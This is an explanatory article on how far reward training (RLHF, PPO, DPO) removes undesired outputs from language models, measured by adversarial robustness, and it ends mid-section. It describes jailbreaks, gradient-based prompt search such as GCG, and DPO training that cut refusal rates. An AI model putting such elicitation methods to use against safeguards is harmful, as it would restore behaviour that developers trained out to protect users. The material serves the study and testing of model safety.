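# Adversarial robustness as a measure of how well reward training removes undesired behaviour from language models

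## What does it mean to train a behaviour out of a language model?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps working as intended when someone looks for inputs that make it fail. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the relevant failures are mostly outputs that the developer has tried to train away, such as insults or dangerous instructions. Developers do much of this training with rewards. They score the model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This makes bad outputs rarer but seldom impossible, and ordinary use gives little idea of how much of the unwanted behaviour is left. One test is to attack the model by searching for prompts that bring the unwanted outputs back and counting how often the search succeeds.

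*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early case of reward training, in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the preferences of about 40 contractors. The resulting InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training made both behaviours less common but did not eliminate them. Defining what it would mean to eliminate a behaviour requires some technical concepts.

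### Outputs, probabilities and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the output ends. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

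A language model samples its output from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt, so the same prompt can yield different outputs, and a behaviour has a probability on each prompt. The model in training, viewed as this distribution, is usually called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions.

Before any reward training, a language model learns to imitate a vast body of internet text, offensive and false passages included. To steer it elsewhere, developers need a measure of what people want. In the usual recipe they ask people to compare outputs. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine outputs to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a reward model, a language model with its final layer replaced so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and an output. Training fits the numbers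 to the comparisons through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer y to y′ = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The gap between two rewards is thus the log odds that a person prefers one output to the other.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts a warm reply with a curt one to a harmless prompt from someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Suppose, with invented scores, that a reply suggesting one practice run and some rest gets a reward of 3, and that a much nastier one, telling the person to cancel because nobody wants to listen anyway, gets −6. The gap of 9 corresponds to odds of about 8,100 to 1 in favour of the kind reply. Real comparisons are rarely so clear. The contractors who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models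 predicted the choices of people who had not contributed to their training data about 70% of the time.

### Moving the probability

With a reward model in hand, the developer can start to shift the policy. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this, draws a prompt from a training set, samples some outputs from the policy, scores them, and changes the model's parameters according to

update ∝ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

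The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely. The baseline b is a typical reward, and subtracting it from an output's reward shows whether that output did better or worse than usual. In a common variant, the baseline for each output is the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt. If four replies to the panicking speaker score 3, 2, 2 and −6, the kindest reply's gradient term is multiplied by 3.67, which pushes its probability up, and the insult's is multiplied by −8.33, which pushes its probability down.

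Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, can take several training steps on one batch of outputs, but it stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved more than a set fraction in the intended direction. It usually also trains another network to estimate the baseline for each token.

Pursuing reward alone has an odd end point. As Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring output, and this would be so even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly. Such a policy would never insult the nervous speaker, but it would also meet every request for a story with the same story. Developers therefore commonly charge the policy for moving away from the reference model π₀, the model as it was before reward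 training. The objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the policy's own outputs, and λ is the weight on the KL penalty. A large λ keeps the policy near its starting point. The penalty also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still reliable. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

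A different route does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives the reward in terms of the policy: λ log(π* / π₀), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one output from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing but the difference. So the developer can put the policy's own probabilities into the formula and train directly on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Lambert describes it as slightly weaker than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, yet still in wide use because it is so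 much simpler.

DPO widens the gap in probability between the two outputs in each pair, but it doesn't necessarily make the preferred output more likely. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected output's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to outputs that appear nowhere in the training data, which could include other examples of the behaviour that training was meant to remove.

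### Drawing the line

Reward training needs only a scale from better to worse, but judging whether a behaviour has been removed requires a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. A simple choice is a threshold η, with an output counting as undesired when r(x, y) < η. If η is −5, the cruel reply to the nervous speaker is undesired, but a curt one with a reward of perhaps −1 is not.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, read samples to choose the reward score below which an output counted as bad. They chose −5 for a reward model whose scores ran from about −7 to 7, and −7 for another whose scores ran from about −10 to 10. These strict thresholds miss some bad outputs, but they avoid counting irrelevant or nonsensical text, which also tends to score low.

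A reward score has no meaning outside its reward model. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the predicted preferences, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, which they set at the average score of the contractors' demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues show that the preferences stay the same even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between outputs to the same prompt therefore do not determine whether −5 on one prompt is as bad as −5 on another. A reward threshold is a working definition of undesired behaviour that someone has to check against actual outputs. Many researchers instead use a judge, meaning a person, classifier or model that marks each output as undesired or not.

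### Average reward, residual probability and the worst prompt

Once the line is there, one can measure a trained policy in several ways, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

Average reward is the mean of r(x, y) over a set of prompts and the policy's outputs to them. Training increases this mean, usually after subtracting the KL penalty.

Residual probability is the chance that an output is undesired when the prompt comes from a stated set, typically one that resembles ordinary use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines a similar quantity, the probability of a given behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. In the paper's setting, the model always outputs its most likely next token, so only the prompt is random.

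The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that a single sampled output to it shows a given behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and reported many prompts for which this probability is small but above zero, including prompts that the model refuses on most draws. Residual probability is the average elicitation probability over the stated set of prompts. An attacker is interested in the highest elicitation probability over all the prompts they might find. Jones and colleagues also study a maximum, but over a given number of prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. An attacker who tailors each prompt to the model can go outside any such distribution.

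Two hypothetical models show how far the measures can diverge. For simplicity, all acceptable outputs from the same model earn the same reward.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of an acceptable output | 3.000 | 2.991 |
| Reward of an undesired output | −6 | −6 |
| Average reward on ordinary prompts | 2.991 | 2.991 |
| Residual probability on ordinary prompts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
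| Highest elicitation probability over prompts an attacker might find | 2% | 90% |

Models A and B look the same when judged by average reward. Over a million ordinary prompts, model A produces about a thousand undesired outputs and model B about one. Yet an attacker can find a prompt that makes model B produce the undesired behaviour nine times in ten, while the best prompt against model A needs about fifty tries on average to do so. This is possible because model B's bad prompt may be so peculiar that no ordinary user would ever type it, in which case it adds next to nothing to the residual probability. The maximum probability cannot be lower than the average if the attacker can use the ordinary prompts too, but that is the only firm link between the two.

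The equal average rewards are not much of a coincidence either, because one undesired output in a thousand lowers model A's average by only 0.009 of a point, which a slight difference in tone elsewhere can offset. Zhao and colleagues found in a toy experiment that several training methods reached nearly the same average reward but left very different probabilities of swearing. They used a small model, a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens, short enough to calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly.

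This gives "trained out" two meanings. The weaker is that the behaviour has become very rare on the prompts people normally send, and the stronger is that no prompt an attacker could feasibly find makes it likely. Model B meets only the weaker standard. Model A does poorly on the weaker standard, and whether it meets the stronger one depends on how acceptable a 2% chance is when an attacker can try repeatedly.

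### Searching for outputs and searching for prompts

A deliberate search for bad behaviour can vary either the prompt or the output. An output search holds the prompt fixed and looks for undesired responses to it. For the nervous speaker, that means finding the cruel replies that the policy could give, however unlikely. Repeated sampling does this slowly. Zhao and colleagues do it faster with a second model that learns to propose low-reward outputs, so that their training method, RePULSe, can make those outputs less likely. An output search shows what the policy could produce on that prompt. The search itself doesn't change the elicitation probability, so a cruel reply with a one-in-a-billion chance is just as unlikely after someone has found it.

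The other option is adversarial search, which varies the prompt to find wording or context that makes undesired outputs likely. People can do this by hand, or they can use other language models or algorithms such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens to append to a prompt. The search tries to raise the elicitation probability itself. A developer can combine the two kinds of search by taking the prompts that attackers find and looking for the worst outputs to them, but only the prompt search gives direct evidence about the highest elicitation probability.

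A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, though Jones and colleagues also use the word for attempts that fail. Because outputs are random, the same jailbreak can work on some attempts and fail on others, and the elicitation probability measures how often it works. A model can also produce undesired outputs without a jailbreak. If the nervous speaker gets a cruel reply to a plain request for help, the training has failed even though nobody attacked the model.

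Nobody can compute the highest elicitation probability for a real model, because that would require trying every prompt. An adversarial search gives a lower bound. If it finds a prompt that produces the behaviour 40% of the time, the maximum is at least 40%. If it finds nothing, the maximum may be low, or the search may have been weak. How much can a developer learn from the results of such searches about whether reward training removed a behaviour or only made it rare on the prompts people usually send?

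## Why does training on average reward leave undesired outputs possible?

An undesired output can survive reward training for two reasons. First, with a KL penalty, the policy that scores best on the training objective still occasionally produces that output, so even perfect training would not remove it. Second, real training falls short of the optimum because it learns from outputs that the policy samples, and the policy samples undesired outputs less often as it improves. Lowering the penalty helps only with the first problem, and training for longer helps only with the second. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, draw much the same distinction between choosing a target distribution and getting a model to match it.

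### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Writing r(y) as λ log exp(r(y)/λ) lets the two sums merge into one:

J(π) = −λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ))]

The expression under the fraction line is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ), makes it one, and the objective becomes

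J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence.

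An exponential is never zero, so π* gives an output zero probability only if the reference model does. Language models give almost every output some probability because their last step, the softmax function, exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, which leaves every token in the vocabulary with a nonzero probability.

How much remains depends on the reward gap. For an undesired output u and an acceptable output a,

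π*(u) / π*(a) = π₀(u) / π₀(a) · exp(−(r(a) − r(u)) / λ)

Suppose that the reference model insults the nervous speaker from the previous section once in 1,000 replies, that all insults earn the same reward, and that every acceptable reply earns a fixed amount more.

| Reward gap | λ | Factor on the odds of an insult | 1 in 1,000 becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 | 1 in 150,000 |
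| 10 | 0.2 | e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 in 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2 | e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 2 | 0.2 | e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045 | 1 in 22 million |

Zhao and colleagues used these two weights with their two reward models. They call both relatively high, and chose them so that training could get close to convergence on limited computing power. With λ at 2, even the optimum produces insults often enough for a large service to notice. With λ at 0.2 and a gap of 10, the optimum produces them too rarely for anyone ever to observe, so any that do appear must come from unfinished training. This reasoning doesn't extend to the smaller gap. If the reward model scores an insult only slightly lower, perhaps because the insult is subtle, the optimum produces it much more often.

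The factor multiplies the reference model's odds, which vary from prompt to prompt. On a prompt that made the reference model insulting 99% of the time, a factor of 0.0067 reduces the odds of an insult from 99:1 to about 0.67:1, which is still a 40% chance. A strong penalty therefore preserves bad behaviour most on the prompts where the reference model behaved worst, so a later method, E-RLHF, changes the reference distribution for harmful prompts.

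Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring outputs, which causes the loss of variety described in the previous section. Korbak and colleagues mention another target for absolute requirements, such as a chatbot that must never curse. This target keeps the reference model's distribution but sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero and rescales the rest. In the formula above, this is equivalent to a reward of minus infinity for cursing and zero for everything else. An objective can therefore require a probability of exactly zero, but a softmax policy can only approach it, at a rate that depends on training.

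### Why progress slows as the output becomes rare

As Zhao and colleagues point out, the usual algorithms lower an output's probability directly only when the policy samples it. A policy with two possible outputs, one acceptable and one undesired, illustrates the effect. The undesired output's reward is lower by Δ. The acceptable output has an adjustable score θₐ and the undesired one θᵤ, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities 1 − p and p. There is no KL penalty.

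Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use the fact that the gradient of average reward with respect to an output's score is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The average here is pΔ below the acceptable output's reward, so

dθᵤ/dt = −p(1 − p)Δ and dθₐ/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

where t is training time in units that absorb the learning rate. The difference θᵤ − θₐ thus falls at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ. Each unit of change in that difference moves p by p(1 − p), which gives

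dp/dt = −2Δp²(1 − p)² ≈ −2Δp² when p is small

and therefore

1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + 2Δt

The undesired output's probability p falls at a rate roughly proportional to p². The policy draws that output a fraction p of the time, and each draw lowers p by a roughly constant percentage, so the absolute reduction per draw also shrinks with p. With Δ = 10, going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes 450 units of time. The next tenfold cut takes 4,500 more, and the one after that, to 1 in a million, takes another 45,000.

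Mei and colleagues proved that this slowness extends from two outputs to any finite number with rewards between 0 and 1. The shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, and it cannot shrink faster if the learning rate is at most 1. Their analysis uses the exact gradient, which requires averaging over every possible output.

Training on sampled batches makes the problem worse, because a rare undesired output may not appear in the batch. Among 1,000 sampled outputs, the chance of seeing no undesired output is 37% when p is 1 in 1,000, 99% when p is 1 in 100,000, and 99.9% when p is 1 in a million. In the two-output case, a batch of only acceptable outputs doesn't change the policy, because every reward equals the average of the others and the update is zero. If acceptable outputs differ in reward, the batch still changes the policy, and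 since probabilities add up to one, raising some outputs can also make the undesired output less likely. For example, if one good reply rises from 50% to 75% and all other outputs shrink in proportion, each of them becomes half as likely. This includes the other good replies as well as the undesired ones, so a policy that has to stay varied can't reduce undesired outputs very much this way.

In Zhao and colleagues' toy experiment, standard methods cut the probability of swearing quickly and then made little further progress. In their larger experiments, doubling the training of the standard methods brought only modest improvement, and they concluded that the policies were nearly converged. That conclusion is reasonable for average reward, but a plateau is weaker evidence of convergence for rare outputs. Under the 1/t law, doubling the training time at best halves their remaining probability,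 even when the optimum is many orders of magnitude lower.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that the slow rate holds for any constant step size, but that a suitable adaptive step size makes the shortfall shrink exponentially. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, rescales its steps but doesn't solve the problem. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains that Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, which mixes many prompts, so a prompt whose rewards hardly vary still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. The paper proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes as the standard deviation of its rewards goes to zero, and that the same holds for PPO. If one output in a million is 10 points worse than the rest, that standard deviation is only 0.01.

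The theorem applies equally to prompts where nearly every output is bad, which are the ones the experiments examined. Three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark had many prompts with low rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning with Adam did little to improve them. Raising the learning rate did not fix this, but a short phase of supervised training on good examples beforehand helped a great deal. Reward training can therefore fail to correct an undesired behaviour both on prompts that reliably elicit it and on prompts that almost never do, because the rewards barely vary in either case.

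A KL penalty doesn't make training remove undesired outputs quickly either. Mei and colleagues also studied a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives all outputs equal probability. Convergence becomes exponential, but to the penalised optimum, where every output keeps some probability. The guaranteed speed is also proportional to the smallest probability in the policy, so training may approach the optimum extremely slowly if that optimum makes bad outputs extremely rare.

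### DPO and the outputs missing from its data

Standard DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs and doesn't sample from the policy during training. It directly lowers the probability of only the rejected outputs in those pairs, so an insult that appears in no pair becomes less likely only as a side effect.

In theory, DPO shares the optimum derived above, which gives every output a non-zero probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that DPO's shortcut around the reward model works only with penalties whose optimum has this property, so replacing the KL penalty would not change it. But in a finite dataset, people may always prefer one output to another. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits best when the reward gap is infinite, which makes the rejected output's optimal probability zero for any λ. In *Robust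 Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) studied a policy with a separate parameter for each output, trained on a dataset in which no output appears twice. They showed that the penalty weight affects how fast training approaches its end point, but not where that point is. Any policy is optimal if it gives all the rejected outputs zero probability and each preferred output more than zero, so an optimal policy may put nearly all its probability on outputs that nobody compared.

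*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain one comparison, in which B beats A. Suppose training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2 (numbers invented here for illustration). B was less likely than A and is now twice as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But C has risen from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the comparison didn't include it.

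In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred outputs while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the outputs that become more likely are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To find out how simple a setup could cause displacement, they trained three small models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in a single token whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

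| Model | Preference trained | Probability of preferred answer | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the displacement was large but harmless. It was harmful when the two answers meant nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as one vector and each token as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves the text vector along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If both tokens express refusal, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors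 have in common, and moving in the remaining direction can raise the score of a token with the opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues next tested safety training on two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two outputs from each model for every request in a benchmark and had a judge mark the refusals. They labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers, and used a reward model to choose between two outputs of the same kind. Training on these pairs with DPO was meant to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the requests, both outputs were refusals, so most of the training consisted of preferring one refusal to another.

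Razin and colleagues fixed this by filtering the training pairs. They devised a score, based on the model's internal vectors, for how similar the two outputs in a pair are, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar outputs. Training with DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred output also kept the refusal rate from dropping, but helped less.

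These models were small and trained only on refusals, with data that happened to contain many near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. Im and colleagues offer a reason. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the worst-hit token in an output typically lost about 10, making it roughly 22,000 times less likely. One such token is enough to make a whole output look improbable, even if the policy would still write something very close to it. A fall in the preferred output's probability is therefore only a warning sign, and someone still has to check which outputs became more likely instead.

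When DPO makes a preferred output less likely early in training, further training tends to make it less likely still. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of summaries for four passes over the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three. A judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that strengthens the penalty on an output as its probability falls, only 4.21% of such summaries kept becoming less likely, and the win rate held at 51.0%.

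Researchers disagree about the cause. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the updates that make rejected outputs less likely, which grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the harm is greatest when the rejected output was already unlikely, and recommends training on pairs closer to what the model itself would write. That may help, but it can't be enough, because the refusal experiment used the models' own outputs.

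### How much can generalisation do?

The 1/t derivation assumes that each output has its own score, and Fisch and colleagues assume something similar about DPO. The main objection to their pessimistic conclusions is that a real language model shares its parameters across all outputs, so lowering the probability of one insult usually lowers that of others. Suppose that the 1-in-1,000 chance of an insult is split equally among 10,000 different insults, and that acceptable replies are just as varied. If the same parameters control all the insults, each insult the policy samples lowers the probability of all of them, and the slowdown is the one calculated above for p = 1/1,000. If every output had its own parameter, the relevant probability would be that of a single insult, 1 in 10 million, and progress would be about 10,000 times slower. With shared parameters, DPO could also suppress insults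 that appear in none of its training pairs.

There is good evidence that preference training carries over to new prompts. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether models give warm advice that loses sight of what the person wanted to achieve. One of the models tested, OLMo-2 7B, is older than the benchmark, so its training cannot have included the questions. On one type of question, the model failed 52.3% of the time both before and after supervised training, and 13.8% of the time after DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines which half of the DPO loss causes such effects. Lowering the probability of rejected outputs had no clear influence on behaviour close to the training data, but late in training it did shape behaviour further from that data. The paper cautiously suggests that this helps explain why DPO generalises better than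 supervised training.

But likelihood displacement is also a form of generalisation. The refusal rate fell because making one refusal less likely made others less likely too, and it rose when the pairs contrasted outputs that were really different. Because outputs share parameters, training generalises whatever distinction the data contain, so a developer can rely on this effect only if the comparisons isolate the undesired behaviour. The favourable results also concern common failures. A drop from 52.3% to 13.8% shows that training affected many outputs it had never scored, but it is little evidence about outputs with a chance of one in a million. Sampling corrects those outputs least, so nearly all the correction would have to come from generalisation.

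## How much can ordinary sampling reveal about rare outputs?

Reward training makes undesired outputs rare, so a test on ordinary prompts can easily miss them. Suppose a developer draws 50,000 prompts at random from those that users send, samples one output to each, and has a judge check them all. The judge finds nothing wrong. If the residual probability is p, the chance of such a clean result from n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a clean result at least 5% likely satisfies

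(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n independent samples contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 50,000 samples the bound is 6 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000 undesired outputs in a billion queries. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, so a popular service can receive a billion queries in less than a day.

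Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean samples. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles. Measuring a rate takes more samples than bounding it. The relative error is about 1/√(np), so measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 10 million samples.

### Many outputs to few prompts

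The rule of three fails if the developer reaches 50,000 by sampling 100 outputs for each of 500 prompts. If every prompt had the same elicitation probability, the bound of 6 in 100,000 would still hold. But if a few prompts produce the behaviour every time and the rest never do, 100 outputs for a prompt reveal no more than one output would. The bound is then 3/500, or 6 in 1,000. A developer who doesn't know how the behaviour is spread over prompts can rely only on this weaker bound.

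The probability of eliciting a rare output varies enormously, even between prompts that mean the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Sampling only from the original prompt would not have revealed the higher probability, however many samples were taken.

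Repeated sampling is still the direct way to measure a single prompt's elicitation probability, because one output reveals very little about it. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, the judge found at least one harmful output from Llama for 74.0% of the requests and from Qwen for 63.9%.

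Judge errors could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. But the figure for Olmo-3-7B was 17.9%, so false alarms explain only a small part of the results for Llama and Qwen, unless the judge made more mistakes on those models' outputs.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger set

Jones and colleagues use the differences between prompts to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to show. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it into a score:

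ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and puts very small probabilities on a convenient scale. One in a million becomes −2.6, one in 10,000 becomes −2.2, and one in two becomes 0.4. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts that score at least ψ) = aψ + b

The forecast for the highest score among n prompts comes from setting the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converting ψ back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

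The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the log of the share of draws above a high value falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type for their scores but don't prove that it applies, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

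For example, suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line puts the tenth-highest elicitation probability at 1 in a million and the highest at 1 in 10,000. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is then about 1 in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. One sample from each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have produced the rare output.

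To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the answer. The main experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute because multiplying its token probabilities requires no sampling. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal fit, which estimates the tail from the mean and spread of all the scores.

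| Forecast of the worst prompt | Ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The ten-score method came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is usually informative but sometimes very wrong, and a developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts will be far off. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

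A harmful answer could take many forms, so a fixed sentence represents it poorly. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and checked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the elicitation probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for error on this scale. No forecast went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line by six.

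### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Another approach is to estimate the residual probability without waiting for failures to occur. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of prompts in which each token is drawn independently. For each, they estimated how often the model's most likely next token is a particular target token. They chose targets with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most targets even once.

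Their first approach was importance sampling. It draws prompts from a different distribution Q, under which the target appears more often, and corrects for the change:

probability of the target = average over Q of [P(x)/Q(x)] · 1[the model outputs the target on x]

Here P is the original distribution of prompts, and the last term is 1 if the target appears and 0 otherwise. If Q makes a prompt 1,000 times more common than P does, a hit on that prompt counts as one thousandth of a hit. One version of the method adjusts the probability of each token separately, and another takes a random walk through whole prompts, using a step adapted from GCG. Both return an estimate of zero if they find no prompts that produce the target.

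The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding any such prompt. The best version runs ordinary prompts and records the vector of activations from which the model computes its token scores. It splits every vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines each first part with each second part, as if the parts were independent. Combining 65,536 real vectors this way produces about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target. If the parts are not independent, the estimate is biased.

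Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both beat ordinary sampling. They still see a case for extrapolation, and give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that gives a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

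In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the same benchmark. They first changed how to score the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton's loss was p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, which is infinite when e is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but nobody would know those probabilities in a real application. Parulekar and Liu's loss is

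p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal. At α = 2 the loss is almost the same as the earlier one, which penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

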